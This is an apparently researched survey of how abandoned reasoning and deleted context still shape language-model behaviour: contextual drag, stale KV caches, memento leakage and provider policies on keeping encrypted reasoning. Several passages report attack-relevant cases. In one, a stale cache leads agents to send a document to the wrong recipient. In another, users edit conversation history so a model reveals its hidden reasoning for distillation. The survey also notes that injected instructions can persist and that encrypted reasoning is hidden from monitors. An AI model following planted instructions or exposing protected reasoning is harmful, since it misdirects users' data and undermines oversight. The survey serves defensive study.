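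But if the branches had stopped influencing the models, accuracy would have been the same with and without the branch in every trace, however the researchers chose the traces. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the branches still affected accuracy in these traces, but weaker evidence that branches lower it on average. However, the text ended with the failed steps, so some continuations may have carried on with the branch instead of dropping it.

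A better test would start with traces chosen regardless of how they end. To distinguish the harm of a failed branch from the benefit of a fresh start, it would also remove equally long stretches that contain no failed attempt. If accuracy rose just as much, the gain would not be due to removing the failed attempt. A third version would replace the branch with other text of the same length, since extra text can affect reasoning whatever its content. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) found that a long additional input made models check their work less often. *MetaShare* (2026), a study of self-improving agents, used a suitable replacement method. It shuffled the descriptions of past failures among the records, so the agent received the same kind and amount of text but the descriptions no longer matched the failures.

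Later studies ran only parts of this test. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) compared continuing a trace with starting over at the same total number of generated tokens. In all nine cases with an exact match, continuing worked better, with a median advantage of 31 points. These traces probably contained some abandoned branches, but keeping the earlier text still helped on balance. However, all nine cases came from traces that had already reached a point where at least three quarters of continuations succeeded. This favours continuing, just as using incorrect traces favours cutting. The experiment also used only one small model, Ministral-3 3B, and didn't examine failed branches separately.

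Results from agents, which use tools over many steps, give little reason to expect that clearing the context always helps. In *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026), a fresh context changed how coding agents failed but didn't make them succeed more often, and it took more time and cost more money. Each condition had only 20 attempts. *Why Pay for Long Reasoning When Rewrite Do Trick?* (2026) replaced agents' earlier reasoning with a compact version. The agents then wrote less in 151 of 172 comparisons, but their successes rose only from 165 to 166 out of 174. Because there were only nine failures to begin with, the experiment could hardly have shown an improvement.

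### When the model knows the attempt is wrong

Putting a complete wrong solution in the prompt gives better controlled evidence. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models problems with one or two incorrect drafts each, and told them to verify each draft before writing a new solution. They compared the results with those from solving the same problems from scratch. Since the drafts were wrong before the new attempts began, the choice of drafts didn't depend on how those attempts turned out.

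On competition mathematics, most of the open models lost around 10 to 20 percentage points. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B lost far more. With one wrong draft, its accuracy on the harder AIME 2024 problems fell from 51.9 to 17.5 percent. GPT-5's accuracy on the same problems fell only from 88.8 to 88.1 percent, though it lost about six points on the harder AIME 2025 problems.

Telling the models that the draft was wrong didn't remove the effect. When GPT-OSS-20B correctly worked this out for itself, it still did much worse than from scratch, whereas NVIDIA's Nemotron models largely recovered and sometimes did better. A model may therefore still draw on an attempt that it has rejected in writing.

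Cheng, Zhu and colleagues used the Game of 24 to study what models take from a draft. Players must combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24, so each attempt forms a tree of operations. The researchers counted the edits needed to turn one tree into another. Solutions written after a wrong draft were closer to that draft than solutions written from scratch were, even when the prompt labelled the draft incorrect. Correct drafts generally improved accuracy, so length alone can't explain the harm done by wrong ones.

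Unrelated text can also be harmful. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) inserted incorrect, misdirecting or irrelevant passages into models' own reasoning, and all three kinds lowered performance. Large models could identify the irrelevant passages almost perfectly when asked, but they recovered from short ones less well than small models did. Of these studies, this one comes closest to replacing a failed branch with other text, but the models hadn't written the inserted passages or chosen to abandon them.

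Training can weaken the effect of a wrong draft. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues trained GPT-OSS-20B on examples in which a model finds an error in a draft and then solves the problem again from the start. Its accuracy on AIME 2024 problems when given a wrong draft rose from 17.5 to 40.6 percent, still below the 51.9 percent it had reached without a draft. The trained model also made less use of correct drafts.

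### Where models go after they leave a branch

*ARBOR* follows branches through a trace instead of removing them. It covers 11,718 traces by Qwen3-8B on three kinds of puzzle: ZebraLogic (working out who lives in which house), the Game of 24, and PlanBench (planning a sequence of actions). A language model labels each written step, and a program uses the labels to build a tree of results and hypotheses. Because the puzzles' solutions can be checked, the program can also work out whether a branch could still have led to a solution.

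In one trace, the model had to make 24 from 1, 7, 8 and 12. It considered 12 × 2, failed to make a 2 from the other numbers, and moved on to 12 − 8. That branch could still have succeeded, since 12 × (8 − 7 + 1) is 24. But by the program's count, 61 percent of switches left a branch that could no longer succeed.

| | ZebraLogic | Game of 24 | PlanBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workable branches the model abandoned and later returned to | 42.9% | 70.7% | 22.0% |
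| Workable branches the model wrongly rejected and later re-entered | 21% | 18% | 1.5% |
| Traces in which the model built on something it had rejected | 48% | 82% | 41% |
| Failing traces that had already held a correct, complete solution | 17.3% | 30.8% | 14.8% |

The model returned much less often to branches it had rejected than to ones it had merely left, so rejecting a good approach can keep a model away from it long afterward. But in most Game of 24 traces, the model still built on a rejected hypothesis at least once. In 96.5 percent of these returns, it reopened the branch without noting that it was doing so, and about 78 percent of the returns led back to a branch that really was a dead end. In a trace with the numbers 2, 2, 3 and 3, the model rejected (3 × 2) × (3 + 2) because it makes 30, then tried (2 × 3) × (2 + 3) three steps later.

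When a model returns to an idea it has rejected, it may still favor the idea, or it may fail to use its own rejection. *LongReasonArena* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports that models that are good at finding facts in long inputs often failed to check whether a number had already appeared in their own long reasoning, which fits the second explanation.

An abandoned branch can also contribute directly to the answer. On ZebraLogic, the model used the abandoned result to derive its final answer in 23 percent of abandonments, compared with 4 percent on the Game of 24 and 7 percent on PlanBench. Abandoning a workable branch mostly just delayed the model. It typically spent about a fifth of the trace's tokens elsewhere before it returned to the branch or the trace ended, but traces with such an abandonment were not clearly more likely to end in a wrong answer.

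Models sometimes abandon a solution they have already finished. Among the failing Game of 24 traces that had contained a correct solution, 54 percent ended with a wrong answer and 34 percent ran out of tokens. These figures cover only failures, so they don't measure how risky it is to continue after finding the answer. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) measured that risk regardless of how the traces ended. It sampled four continuations from each of 379 points at which a small distilled model already had the right answer to a mathematics problem. Accuracy fell by only 3.6 percentage points on average, and all four continuations kept the answer at 348 of the 379 points.

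The figures on abandoned branches are less certain than those on correct solutions, which the program can check directly. Human experts confirmed only 32 percent of the steps that *ARBOR* flagged as abandoning a workable branch or subgoal, partly because the text rarely shows whether a branch could still have worked. The results also come from one model with 8 billion parameters.

### Before the model switches

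To find the vectors for their steering experiment on the three primes, Troitskii and colleagues searched the hidden states of a version of Llama-3.1-8B distilled from DeepSeek-R1. At layer 15, they decomposed these states into 32,768 features, using a method that finds features across the distilled model and the model it came from. They then estimated how much each feature, at the token just before "wait", contributed to the probability of that word:

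> contribution = P("wait") − P("wait" with the feature set to zero)

They examined the 50 features that most raised the probability of "wait" and the 50 that most lowered it. Many of the features that raised it were active where the model backtracked, but some that lowered it were active where the model restarted its reasoning or wrapped up. A state that makes "wait" less likely can therefore still lead the model to leave its current branch. This fits *ARBOR*'s finding that models seldom write that they are abandoning a branch. A model that reasons in vectors can backtrack without writing anything.

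It is less clear that these features represent a decision to switch. When the researchers strengthened features from the first group, the model often just repeated "wait" over and over. They suspect some of these features only produce the word. They also used four features to steer the first 100 tokens of the model's responses to 100 mathematics problems. Three left accuracy close to the original 81 percent, and the fourth lowered it to 61 percent. All four lengthened the typical response by 21 to 45 percent.

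The written steps also contain some signs that the model is about to abandon a workable branch. *ARBOR* trained a classifier on the tree of written steps to distinguish steps just before such an abandonment from similar steps where the model stayed. On the Game of 24, given one step of each kind, the classifier ranked the one before an abandonment higher 91 percent of the time. The model tended to leave a branch when it had tried nothing further on it and hadn't checked its latest result. Troitskii and colleagues did not compare their features with a predictor of this kind, so it is unclear how much the hidden states add to what an observer could learn from the written steps.

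## Deleted reasoning that stays in the cache

Software that deletes reasoning from the context can keep some or all of the cached keys and values, which saves time recomputing them. The remaining text then no longer determines the model's state, so two sessions with the same text can produce different answers.

Suppose software deletes the running totals 4, 9 and 16 from the odd-numbers trace after the model has written "Pair them from the ends instead". In *KVEraser*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe two routes by which a deleted passage can still affect the next token:

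- The passage's own keys and values are still in the cache, and the next token attends to them directly.
- The passage's keys and values are gone, but the model computed those of the later text while the passage was in view. The next token attends to the later text, whose vectors still reflect the passage.

By the second route, the vectors for "Pair" might reflect that 4, 9 and 16 are square numbers, even though those numbers are no longer in the text or the cache.

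A deletion is complete only if the cache matches what the model would compute from the remaining text. The cache entries before the deleted passage are already correct, so only the entries after it need recomputing. The amount of recomputation therefore depends mostly on how much text follows the passage. Deleting ten tokens near the start of a 30,000-token context means processing nearly all of it again.

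### Rejected branches in an agent's cache

Software that runs an agent may let the model explore an option, reject the result, and delete that branch from the transcript before the agent acts. Developers then expect the agent to behave as if the branch had never existed. In *Aborted but Not Forgotten*, Zhang and Yang (2026) call this guarantee rollback consistency and divide it into two conditions. Write L for the transcript that remains, K for the cache that the model actually uses, and C(L) for the cache it would compute from L alone:

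> same state: K = C(L)
>
> same action: action(K, x) = action(C(L), x) for every next input x

Identical caches lead to identical actions, but different caches can too, because leftover vectors don't always change what a model does.

To test the second condition, Zhang and Yang varied only the cache. An agent had to send an internal document to an approved recipient. It read text naming another recipient during a branch that the software later rejected and deleted from the transcript. The software then asked the agent to choose a recipient and send the document. In one version of the test, the cache was stale: it still held the branch's keys and values. In the other, the software had rebuilt the cache from the remaining transcript. The new tokens were the same in both versions and never mentioned the other recipient.

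They tested nine variants of the branch on each of seven open models, with greedy decoding. For comparison, they also ran each variant with the branch still in the text. The table shows the number of variants in which the agent sent the document to the wrong recipient.

| Model | Stale cache | Branch still in the text | Rebuilt cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini (3.8 billion parameters) | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
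| GLM-4-9B | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 6 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1 of 9 | 1 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Phi-4 (14 billion parameters) | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 | 0 of 9 |
| All models | 25 of 63 | 25 of 63 | 0 of 63 |

The stale cache led to the same outcome as the visible text in all 63 cases, so deleting the text alone didn't change where the document went. The three models that never made the mistake also ignored the other recipient when the branch was visible, so the deletion doesn't explain why they avoided it. Their caches still contained the branch, which might have affected their output under a different prompt.

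A stale cache is also longer than a rebuilt one, which shifts the positions of the new tokens. To check whether this shift caused the mistakes, Zhang and Yang replaced the other recipient's name with the same number of neutral tokens and left the rest of the branch unchanged. The 25 mistakes fell to zero, so the deleted content caused them, not the length of the cache. With random sampling instead of greedy decoding, Phi-3.5-mini still made the mistake in at least 178 of 180 runs with the stale cache and in none with the rebuilt one, so the wrong answer was not just slightly more likely than the right one.

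Instead of rebuilding the cache, software can cut it back to its length before the branch or restore a copy saved at that point. Cutting back and restoring each prevented every mistake in the four models that had made any. Cutting back works here because the software keeps no text written after the branch, and nothing before the branch depends on it.

Telling the model to disregard rejected content works less well. On five of the models, this reduced mistakes from 25 to 14 out of 45, but it didn't help GLM-4-9B at all. Zhang and Yang point out that nothing in the cache marks the leftover vectors as rejected. Even naming the unwanted passage may not be enough. Li and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B questions about long documents, each with an inserted passage chosen because it misled the model. When they quoted the passage and told the model to ignore it, the model still got 625 of 822 questions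 wrong.

These failures occur only in software that keeps a session's cache and adds each new turn to it. The documentation of Hugging Face's transformers library describes this method, and Zhang and Yang reproduced the failures with it. They also reproduced them with LangGraph, a framework for building agents, whose rollback function restores the transcript but is not guaranteed to restore the cache. vLLM and SGLang, two widely used systems for serving models, are not affected by default. They look up cached vectors by matching the text of each request, so they never reuse vectors from a branch that the request leaves out. Zhang and Yang list the caches of commercial providers as unknown. Whether a provider keeps old reasoning in the context at all is a separate policy choice.

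### When later text depends on what is gone

The software cannot cut the cache back when the deleted passage is in the middle of text that needs to stay. It can remove the passage's keys and values and shift the rest to close the gap, but the keys and values for the later text were computed with the passage in view. Li and colleagues tried this on the same 822 questions, and Qwen3-8B got 329 wrong. About half of the wrong answers were based on the deleted passage.

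An inconsistent cache can also cause errors unrelated to the deleted content. In a simpler test, the context contained two numbers with the same label, and the researchers deleted the first. When asked for the number, the model often gave the second one but added others that matched neither. A drop in accuracy after such an edit therefore does not by itself show that the deleted text still has an effect.

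Li (2026), in *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, examined what the later vectors contain. In one example, the prompt said that the agent may cancel an order only if its status is pending, and then gave an order's status. After the model had processed the prompt, Li changed the status from "pending" to "shipped" in parts of the cache and measured how far the decision moved from "cancel" to "deny". A score of 0 means the model decided as if nothing had changed, and a score of 1 means it decided as if the prompt had said "shipped" from the start.

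In most of the models, the decision hardly depended on the keys and values of the status. On Llama-3.1-8B, replacing only these gave a score of −0.03, while recomputing everything after the status gave 1. Mistral-7B was a partial exception, where replacing only these gave 0.14.

The later tokens held the result of applying the rule to the status, not just a copy of the status. Li tested this by keeping the status the same and changing one word of the rule, which reversed the correct decision. Copying the later tokens' keys and values from a run with the changed rule reversed the model's decision almost completely, while copying those of the changed word did nothing. In three Qwen3 and Llama models, the eight most influential positions scored between 0.74 and 0.79 by themselves, while eight random ones scored at most 0.035. Punctuation and line breaks were especially common among the influential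 positions. The gap between influential and random positions was smaller in Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, at 0.95 against 0.48.

Written reasoning can override these stored conclusions. When Qwen3-8B wrote out its reasoning before deciding, changing only the status corrected the decision, because the reasoning referred back to the status. The same edit had no effect without written reasoning.

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Positions Are Not Facts*, separated the effect of old vectors from that of shifted positions. In one example, a text states that Mike Mignola created the character Abe Sapien and works for Dark Horse Comics, and that Andrew Stanton works for Pixar. An update then names Stanton as the creator. The researchers hid the original statement about the creator, then asked who employs the creator of Abe Sapien now and who did according to the earlier records. The correct answers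 are Pixar and Dark Horse Comics, respectively. The text still mentions Dark Horse Comics, but the link from Abe Sapien to Mignola is hidden.

They compared keeping the later tokens' vectors with recomputing them at the same positions while the old statement stayed hidden. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in 600 such cases.

| Model | Earlier facts, vectors kept | Earlier facts, vectors recomputed | Current facts, vectors kept | Current facts, vectors recomputed |
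|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 74.0 | 32.7 | 86.3 | 93.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 80.2 | 60.3 | 66.3 | 69.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.3 | 44.8 | 84.2 | 95.7 |

Recomputing the vectors lowered accuracy on questions about the earlier facts by 20 to 41 percentage points. Accuracy on questions about the current facts rose in both Qwen models and did not fall in Llama, so recomputing had not simply damaged the cache. Moving the old vectors to new positions without recomputing them changed accuracy on the earlier facts by at most 1.2 points. The later vectors must therefore have held information from the hidden statement, which helped the models answer questions about the earlier facts and interfered with their answers about the current ones.

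### Summaries that hold more than their words

In April 2026, researchers at Microsoft published a system that deletes a model's reasoning as it goes along. Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MEMENTO*, trained models to repeat four steps:

1. The model reasons for a while and marks the end of this block of text with a special token. Blocks in the training data averaged about 1,150 tokens.
2. With the block still in view, the model writes a short summary of it, called a memento. These averaged 194 tokens.
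3. Software removes the block's keys and values from the cache but keeps those of the memento.
4. The model starts the next block. It can now attend to the question, the mementos so far and the new block, but not to any earlier block.

One problem from AIME 2026 asks about all sequences of integers that start at 4, rise in equal steps, and include both 24 and 34. After its first block of reasoning, Qwen3-32B wrote a memento recording that the step must divide both 20 and 30, which leaves 1, 2, 5 and 10. Software then removed the reasoning behind this list, but the list's keys and values came from hidden states that the model had computed while attending to that reasoning.

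In training, the models first learned to write blocks and mementos with all the text visible. They then practised with finished blocks hidden, though each memento could still attend to the block it summarised. In Qwen3-32B, the method cut the cache's peak size on AIME 2026 problems by more than half. Accuracy was 72.6 percent, compared with 74.1 percent for a copy of the model trained on the same reasoning without blocks or mementos.

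Kontonis and colleagues tested whether the mementos' vectors matter beyond their words. Each time their trained version of Qwen3-8B finished a memento, the software discarded the memento's keys and values and recomputed them from the same words with the block hidden. When the model continued from the recomputed vectors, its accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 66.1 to 50.8 percent.

The comparison is based on only 30 problems, with 64 runs of each in the normal condition and 8 in the other. The smaller number of runs makes the second figure less precise but doesn't push it up or down. If we treat every run as independent, the standard error of the difference is:

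> √(0.661 × 0.339 ÷ 1,920 + 0.508 × 0.492 ÷ 240) ≈ 0.034

The 15.3-point drop is about 4.5 times this, so it is unlikely to come from chance variation between runs. The drop could still be much larger or smaller on other problems.

The reason accuracy fell is less clear. In the second stage of training, the model learned to continue from mementos whose vectors it had computed while it could attend to the block. It was never trained on recomputed mementos, which lack information from the block but are also unfamiliar to the model. The unfamiliarity alone could lower accuracy. Training another copy of the model on recomputed mementos would help separate the two causes.

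Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that lost information accounts for at least part of the drop. They didn't train their models with either kind of vector, and recomputing hurt performance only where the hidden statement was needed. But looking up an employer is very different from solving a competition problem, so we can't use their figures to estimate how much of the 15-point drop comes from lost information.

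### A passcode in a deleted block

Kontonis and colleagues also tested what a memento's vectors contain. They inserted a random five-digit passcode, unrelated to the problem, into the second block of a reasoning trace and ran the model over it. The mementos didn't mention the passcode. They trained a probe to predict each digit from the keys and values of a single memento, and tested it only on passcodes that were not in its training data. Guessing would get 10 percent of the digits right.

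| Memento that the probe read | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| First, written before the passcode appeared | Chance level | Chance level |
| Second, written with the passcode in view | 65.2% | 71.2% |
| Third, written after software removed the passcode | 26.7% | 23.0% |

The third memento could attend to the second memento and to the third block, which could also attend to the second memento. Information about the passcode must have reached the third memento through these paths, because the passcode's own keys and values had been deleted. The first memento serves as a check, because better-than-chance probe results there would have suggested a flaw in the experiment.

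Most of the information in the third memento was in the upper layers. In Qwen3-8B, the probe got 10.8 percent of the digits right from the fourth layer and 26.5 percent from the last. In Qwen3-32B, the figures were 12.8 and 22.4 percent. One would expect this pattern if information has to pass through intermediate tokens, since each move between positions takes at least one layer.

Kontonis and colleagues repeated the experiment on a four-layer toy model with 810,000 parameters. It processed sequences of ten blocks, each containing five random digits and a running total. A probe recovered 26.2 percent of a block's digits from the next memento and 21.4 percent from the one after that. Seven mementos later, the probe still did 1.3 times as well as chance. The amount of leaked information stayed about the same during training, while the model's task accuracy rose from 77 to 95 percent.

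They conclude that the leak comes from the architecture and isn't learned. The architecture makes the leak possible, but a model that is already 77 percent accurate has learned a good deal, so a model with random weights would be a better test of that conclusion. The running totals also depend on the digits, so the probe may have picked up part of its signal from text that was still visible.

The passcode experiment shows that a probe can read deleted information, but not that the model uses it. Recomputing the mementos changes the model's answers, but doesn't show which information made the difference. *AbridgeKV* (2026) tests whether a model can use a specific piece of deleted information. Its method compresses each block of reasoning into the keys and values of special pause tokens, which have no meaning as words. The researchers planted a value in a block, let the software remove the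 block's own vectors, and later asked the model for the value. The model answered correctly in 73 percent of 372 cases, compared with 98 percent when the full cache was available. When the researchers also removed the vectors of the block's pause tokens, the model never answered correctly.

Recall was no worse after eight further compressions than after one. The model's ordinary solutions also depended on the pause-token vectors. When a block reused a number from the block before it, the model gave the number's later digits a probability of 0.99. This fell to about 0.69 if the researchers removed the earlier block's vectors or replaced them with those of another block. The model had learned to store information this way, so the experiment can't show how much an ordinary summary would preserve.

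### Removing the remaining influence

Recomputing all the text after a deletion is reliable but slow, so researchers have looked for faster repairs. On the questions with misleading passages, Li and colleagues recomputed only the first 15 percent of the text after the deleted passage, which reduced wrong answers from 329 to 165. Recomputing the same amount at the end of the text, next to the question, left 325 wrong answers. The model's errors therefore depended much more on the text just after the deleted passage than on the text closest to the question.

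In *Budgeted KV-Cache Repair for Evolving Contexts*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) chose which parts to recompute by relevance. They found that recomputing whole stretches of text could work much better than recomputing the same number of scattered tokens. In controlled tests on five models, recomputing 2 to 5 percent of the later text recovered most of the lost performance.

The KVEraser method leaves the later text unchanged. It replaces the deleted passage's keys and values with ones that a trained add-on to the model generates to counteract the passage's influence. This reduced the number of wrong answers to 94, but nearly half of those still relied on the deleted passage.

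A repair can improve the model's answers without removing every trace of the deleted text from the cache. In *Can an AI Assistant Really Forget?*, Ramesh (2026) modified Google's Gemma 3 so that it could exclude a deleted exchange's own keys and values from its long-range memory. The model then revealed fewer deleted answers than when Ramesh only told it to forget them. But a test designed for each deleted record could still distinguish the edited memory from one that had never contained the record.

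Some models, such as the 48-billion-parameter Kimi Linear, have layers that maintain a running memory instead of separate keys and values for every token. Each new token updates this memory, so software can't simply remove one passage's share. *Exact Record Omission in Delta Attention* (2026) reports that Kimi Linear could stop stating a deleted fact while its memory still differed from that of a run without the fact. Restoring a saved copy of the memory and replaying the text without the deleted record removed this difference in all 80 contexts tested. The memory and the scores for the next token then matched those of a model that had never processed the record. This method requires storage for the saved copies and time to process the later text again.

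## What happens to reasoning between turns of a conversation

When a user sends another message, software assembles a new input for the model from the conversation so far. The company that runs the model decides whether this input includes the model's earlier reasoning. Since early 2025, AI companies have moved from deleting old reasoning towards keeping it, while showing people less of it.

### Starting again each turn

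DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, receives none of its reasoning from earlier turns. *A First-Principles Theory of Slow Thinking and Active Perception* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software deletes that reasoning, discards the whole key-value cache, and processes the remaining questions and answers from scratch. This takes more computation than editing the cache, but it leaves no stale vectors behind.

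Yang and colleagues call a model that works this way forgetful. Suppose z and z′ are two conversations with the same questions and answers but different reasoning in between. The model is forgetful if, for every such pair:

> P(next reasoning and all later text | z) = P(next reasoning and all later text | z′)

In the second turn of a conversation, with questions q, reasoning y and replies r, this means:

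> P(y₂, r₂ | q₁, y₁, r₁, q₂) = P(y₂, r₂ | q₁, r₁, q₂)

The old reasoning y₁ can still affect later turns indirectly, because it influenced the reply r₁, which stays in the conversation. In the odd-numbers example, the answer 2,500 carries over to the next turn but the pairing trick doesn't.

In an example from the same paper, a user asks a mathematics question. The model works out a detailed proof in its reasoning but replies with only the final answer. If the user then asks about a step in the proof, the model has to produce a new proof, because the first one is gone. The new proof may differ from the first, so the user may get a correct explanation of the answer that doesn't describe how the model first reached it.

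DeepSeek gives no reason for the deletion. Yang and colleagues suggest that it saves computation and avoids the drop in performance that very long contexts can cause. It also simplifies the mathematics of training. Calculating the probability of a reply means adding up the probabilities of all the reasoning that could have led to it. With N possible pieces of reasoning per turn, a conversation of k turns has N^k combinations, but if the model deletes earlier reasoning, only the N possibilities in the latest turn matter. If N were 1,000 and k were 5, there would be 1,000 terms instead of 10^15.

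They would still prefer models to keep their reasoning, and compare this to a reader whose insight in chapter 5 of a textbook helps with chapter 9. They argue on theoretical grounds that a model that can draw on earlier reasoning can represent more complicated patterns in text.

### Keeping the reasoning but encrypting it

Anthropic's developer guide, *Thinking*, describes both the older practice of discarding reasoning between turns and the newer one of keeping it. Suppose a user asks Claude about the weather in Paris. Claude reasons, calls a weather tool, receives "20°C, sunny", reasons again and answers. This is all a single turn, and Claude needs its reasoning until the turn ends. If the user then asks a follow-up question, Anthropic's interface removes that reasoning from the context of older Claude models, even if the developer sends it back. By default, Claude Opus models from 4.5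 onwards, Sonnet models from 4.6 onwards, Haiku 5.5 and all the Fable and Mythos models keep the reasoning from every earlier turn.

People now see less of models' reasoning than they used to, although the models have access to more of their own earlier reasoning. According to Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 3.7 still returned its full reasoning to developers in 2025, while the Claude 4 models returned a summary. A separate model writes the summaries, and the model that did the reasoning never receives them. The newest models return a summary only if the developer requests one. No setting returns the original text, and Anthropic warns that some models may refuse requests to repeat their reasoning in a reply.

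The developer receives a thinking block, Anthropic's term for one piece of reasoning. Its readable field contains a summary or nothing, and another field contains an encrypted copy of the full reasoning. When the developer sends the block back with the next message, Anthropic's server decrypts the copy and puts the original reasoning into the model's input. The server ignores anything the developer writes in a readable field that was empty. Some models also write short progress notes for the person watching them work. The developer receives only summaries of these notes, while the model gets the full notes back.

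OpenAI has made a similar change. Its guide *Reasoning models*, from the time of GPT-5.5, describes a conversation in which questions and answers carry over to the next step but the reasoning doesn't. Reasoning did carry over during tool use. In OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, for example, o4-mini reasons about a question on the weather in Paris and calls a function, and the developer returns its reasoning along with the function's result. The "all_turns" setting lets reasoning carry over between turns as well. OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to models from many companies, lists the setting only for GPT-5.6 and newer models, and OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* confirms that GPT-6 supports it.

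Developers who use OpenAI's models can keep the reasoning in two ways. They can store it themselves as encrypted "reasoning items", which OpenAI now returns by default, and send these back with the next request. Or they can let OpenAI store the response, for 30 days by default, and refer to it by an identifier. Either way, they can read only a summary of the reasoning, and only if they request one.

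Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025. Its developer guide for the model uses the term "thought signatures" for encrypted representations of the model's reasoning. Developers must send these signatures back when the model is calling functions, or the API rejects the request. They may leave the signatures out in ordinary chat, but Google warns that this makes the model's answers worse.

| Provider | What the model sees again | What the developer holds | What a person can read |
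|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Earlier questions and answers only | The full reasoning, for anyone who runs this open model | The full reasoning |
| Anthropic, older models | Reasoning from the current turn | An encrypted copy of the full reasoning | Usually a summary |
| Anthropic, newest models | Reasoning from all turns, if the developer returns it unchanged and the model can read it | An encrypted copy of the full reasoning | A summary on request, otherwise nothing |
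| OpenAI | Reasoning from all turns or only the current one, depending on the model and setting | Encrypted reasoning items, or the identifier of a response that OpenAI stores | A summary on request |
| Google, Gemini 3 | Reasoning restored from the signatures that the developer returns | Encrypted thought signatures | A summary on request |

### Tying reasoning to its conversation

Encryption alone didn't keep Claude's reasoning hidden. Claude sees the decrypted text of a thinking block, so a user could get Claude to print it by editing the conversation that came before the block. *Preserved thinking*, an announcement on Anthropic's help site, explains that companies used this technique for distillation, training other models on Claude's reasoning without permission. Claude's ability to repeat the reasoning also shows that returned reasoning is fully available to the model.

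Anthropic now checks that everything before a thinking block, including the instructions, list of tools and earlier messages, is the same as when Claude wrote the block. If anything has changed, the request fails, or the interface drops the affected blocks and Claude answers without them. The check applies to every account that uses Claude Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2. On Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies only to accounts opened on or after August 31, 2026. OpenAI likewise tells developers to preserve the history that produced a reasoning item.

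Reasoning can also disappear for one turn and then come back. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Preserved thinking*, Claude Opus 5.5 can't read reasoning from Claude Fable 5.1, so if a developer switches from Fable to Opus partway through a conversation, Opus answers without Fable's reasoning. If the developer switches back, Fable can read that reasoning again, unless the developer has deleted it. Two models can therefore share the same visible conversation but have different records of the reasoning behind it.

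### Removing a secret from the history

Suppose a user pastes a log file containing the password "heron-4471" and asks Claude why a login fails. In its reasoning, Claude copies the password to compare it with one in a settings file. Later, the developer deletes the password from the user's message. The encrypted reasoning still contains it, so if the developer sends that reasoning back, the password is in the model's input again.

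The developer can search the visible replies for the password but not the encrypted reasoning, so they can't tell which thinking blocks contain it. Besides the block right after the user's message, later blocks can repeat the password or contain a conclusion drawn from it, such as that the last digit is wrong. Anthropic therefore advises developers who remove a secret to remove every thinking block after the first place where the secret appears. Earlier blocks can stay, because Claude wrote them before it had seen the password.

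The same advice covers personal data and injected text, such as instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page. Claude's later reasoning might contain a plan to follow those instructions, and deleting the web page would not remove the plan. The passcode in the *MEMENTO* experiment also remained after the text containing it was gone, but in cached vectors, whereas here the deleted content remains as ordinary text that only the model can read.

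The check on earlier messages catches this mistake on the accounts it covers, because deleting the password changes the history of every later block. On other accounts, the request can go through with the password still in the reasoning. Anthropic notes that someone inspecting a transcript can't see private information in encrypted blocks, which also matters for people who monitor models. On some models, Anthropic therefore lets only the account that created a block, or a linked account, use it.

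Removing the blocks discards everything else Claude had worked out in them, and Anthropic warns that it can make Claude write significantly more.

### What a model gains from its old reasoning

*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, October 2026) tested how much it helps a model to get its earlier reasoning back. Two open models from Alibaba, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, managed a small file system with three log files and a report. The model had to archive every unlocked log file, never touch a locked file, and leave the report locked at the end. It could give one command per turn, for at most eight turns.

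The first message listed the locked files. After the agent's second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job toggled the lock on a random file. The agent learned which file had changed but not whether it was now locked. For example, if beta.log started out locked and the job toggled it twice, it was locked again. All the commands and messages stayed in the prompt in every condition, so the agent could always work out again which files were locked without its old reasoning.

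The table shows how often the agent broke the rule, as a share of its attempts to move or delete a file still waiting in the log folder. An episode counts as a success if the agent finished the task without touching a locked file.

| Model | Reasons before each command? | What stays from earlier turns | Attempts on locked files | Successful episodes | Reasoning per turn (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
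| Qwen3-8B | No | Commands only | 22.8% | 44% | None |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | Commands only | 1.9% | 76% | About 8,300 |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | Replies | 2.3% | 74% | About 8,300 |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | Replies and reasoning | 1.4% | 76% | About 3,600 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | No | Commands only | 15.2% | 35% | None |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Yes | Commands only | 4.8% | 53% | About 1,200 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Yes | Replies | 3.7% | 53% | About 900 |
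| Qwen3.5-9B | Yes | Replies and reasoning | 3.4% | 65% | About 800 |

Most of the benefit came from new reasoning before each command. For Qwen3-8B, this cut violations by 20.9 percentage points. Also keeping the old reasoning cut them by only another 0.5 points, which could be chance. Qwen3.5-9B, however, succeeded more often when it kept its old reasoning. It was then more likely to leave the report locked at the end, even though every prompt stated that goal.

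Keeping the old reasoning cut the amount Qwen3-8B wrote by more than half, even where it hardly affected the model's actions. The model wrote about 3,600 characters per turn with the old reasoning and 8,300 without it, or about 29,000 and 66,000 over eight turns. The most likely explanation is that the model could look up its earlier conclusions instead of working them out again.

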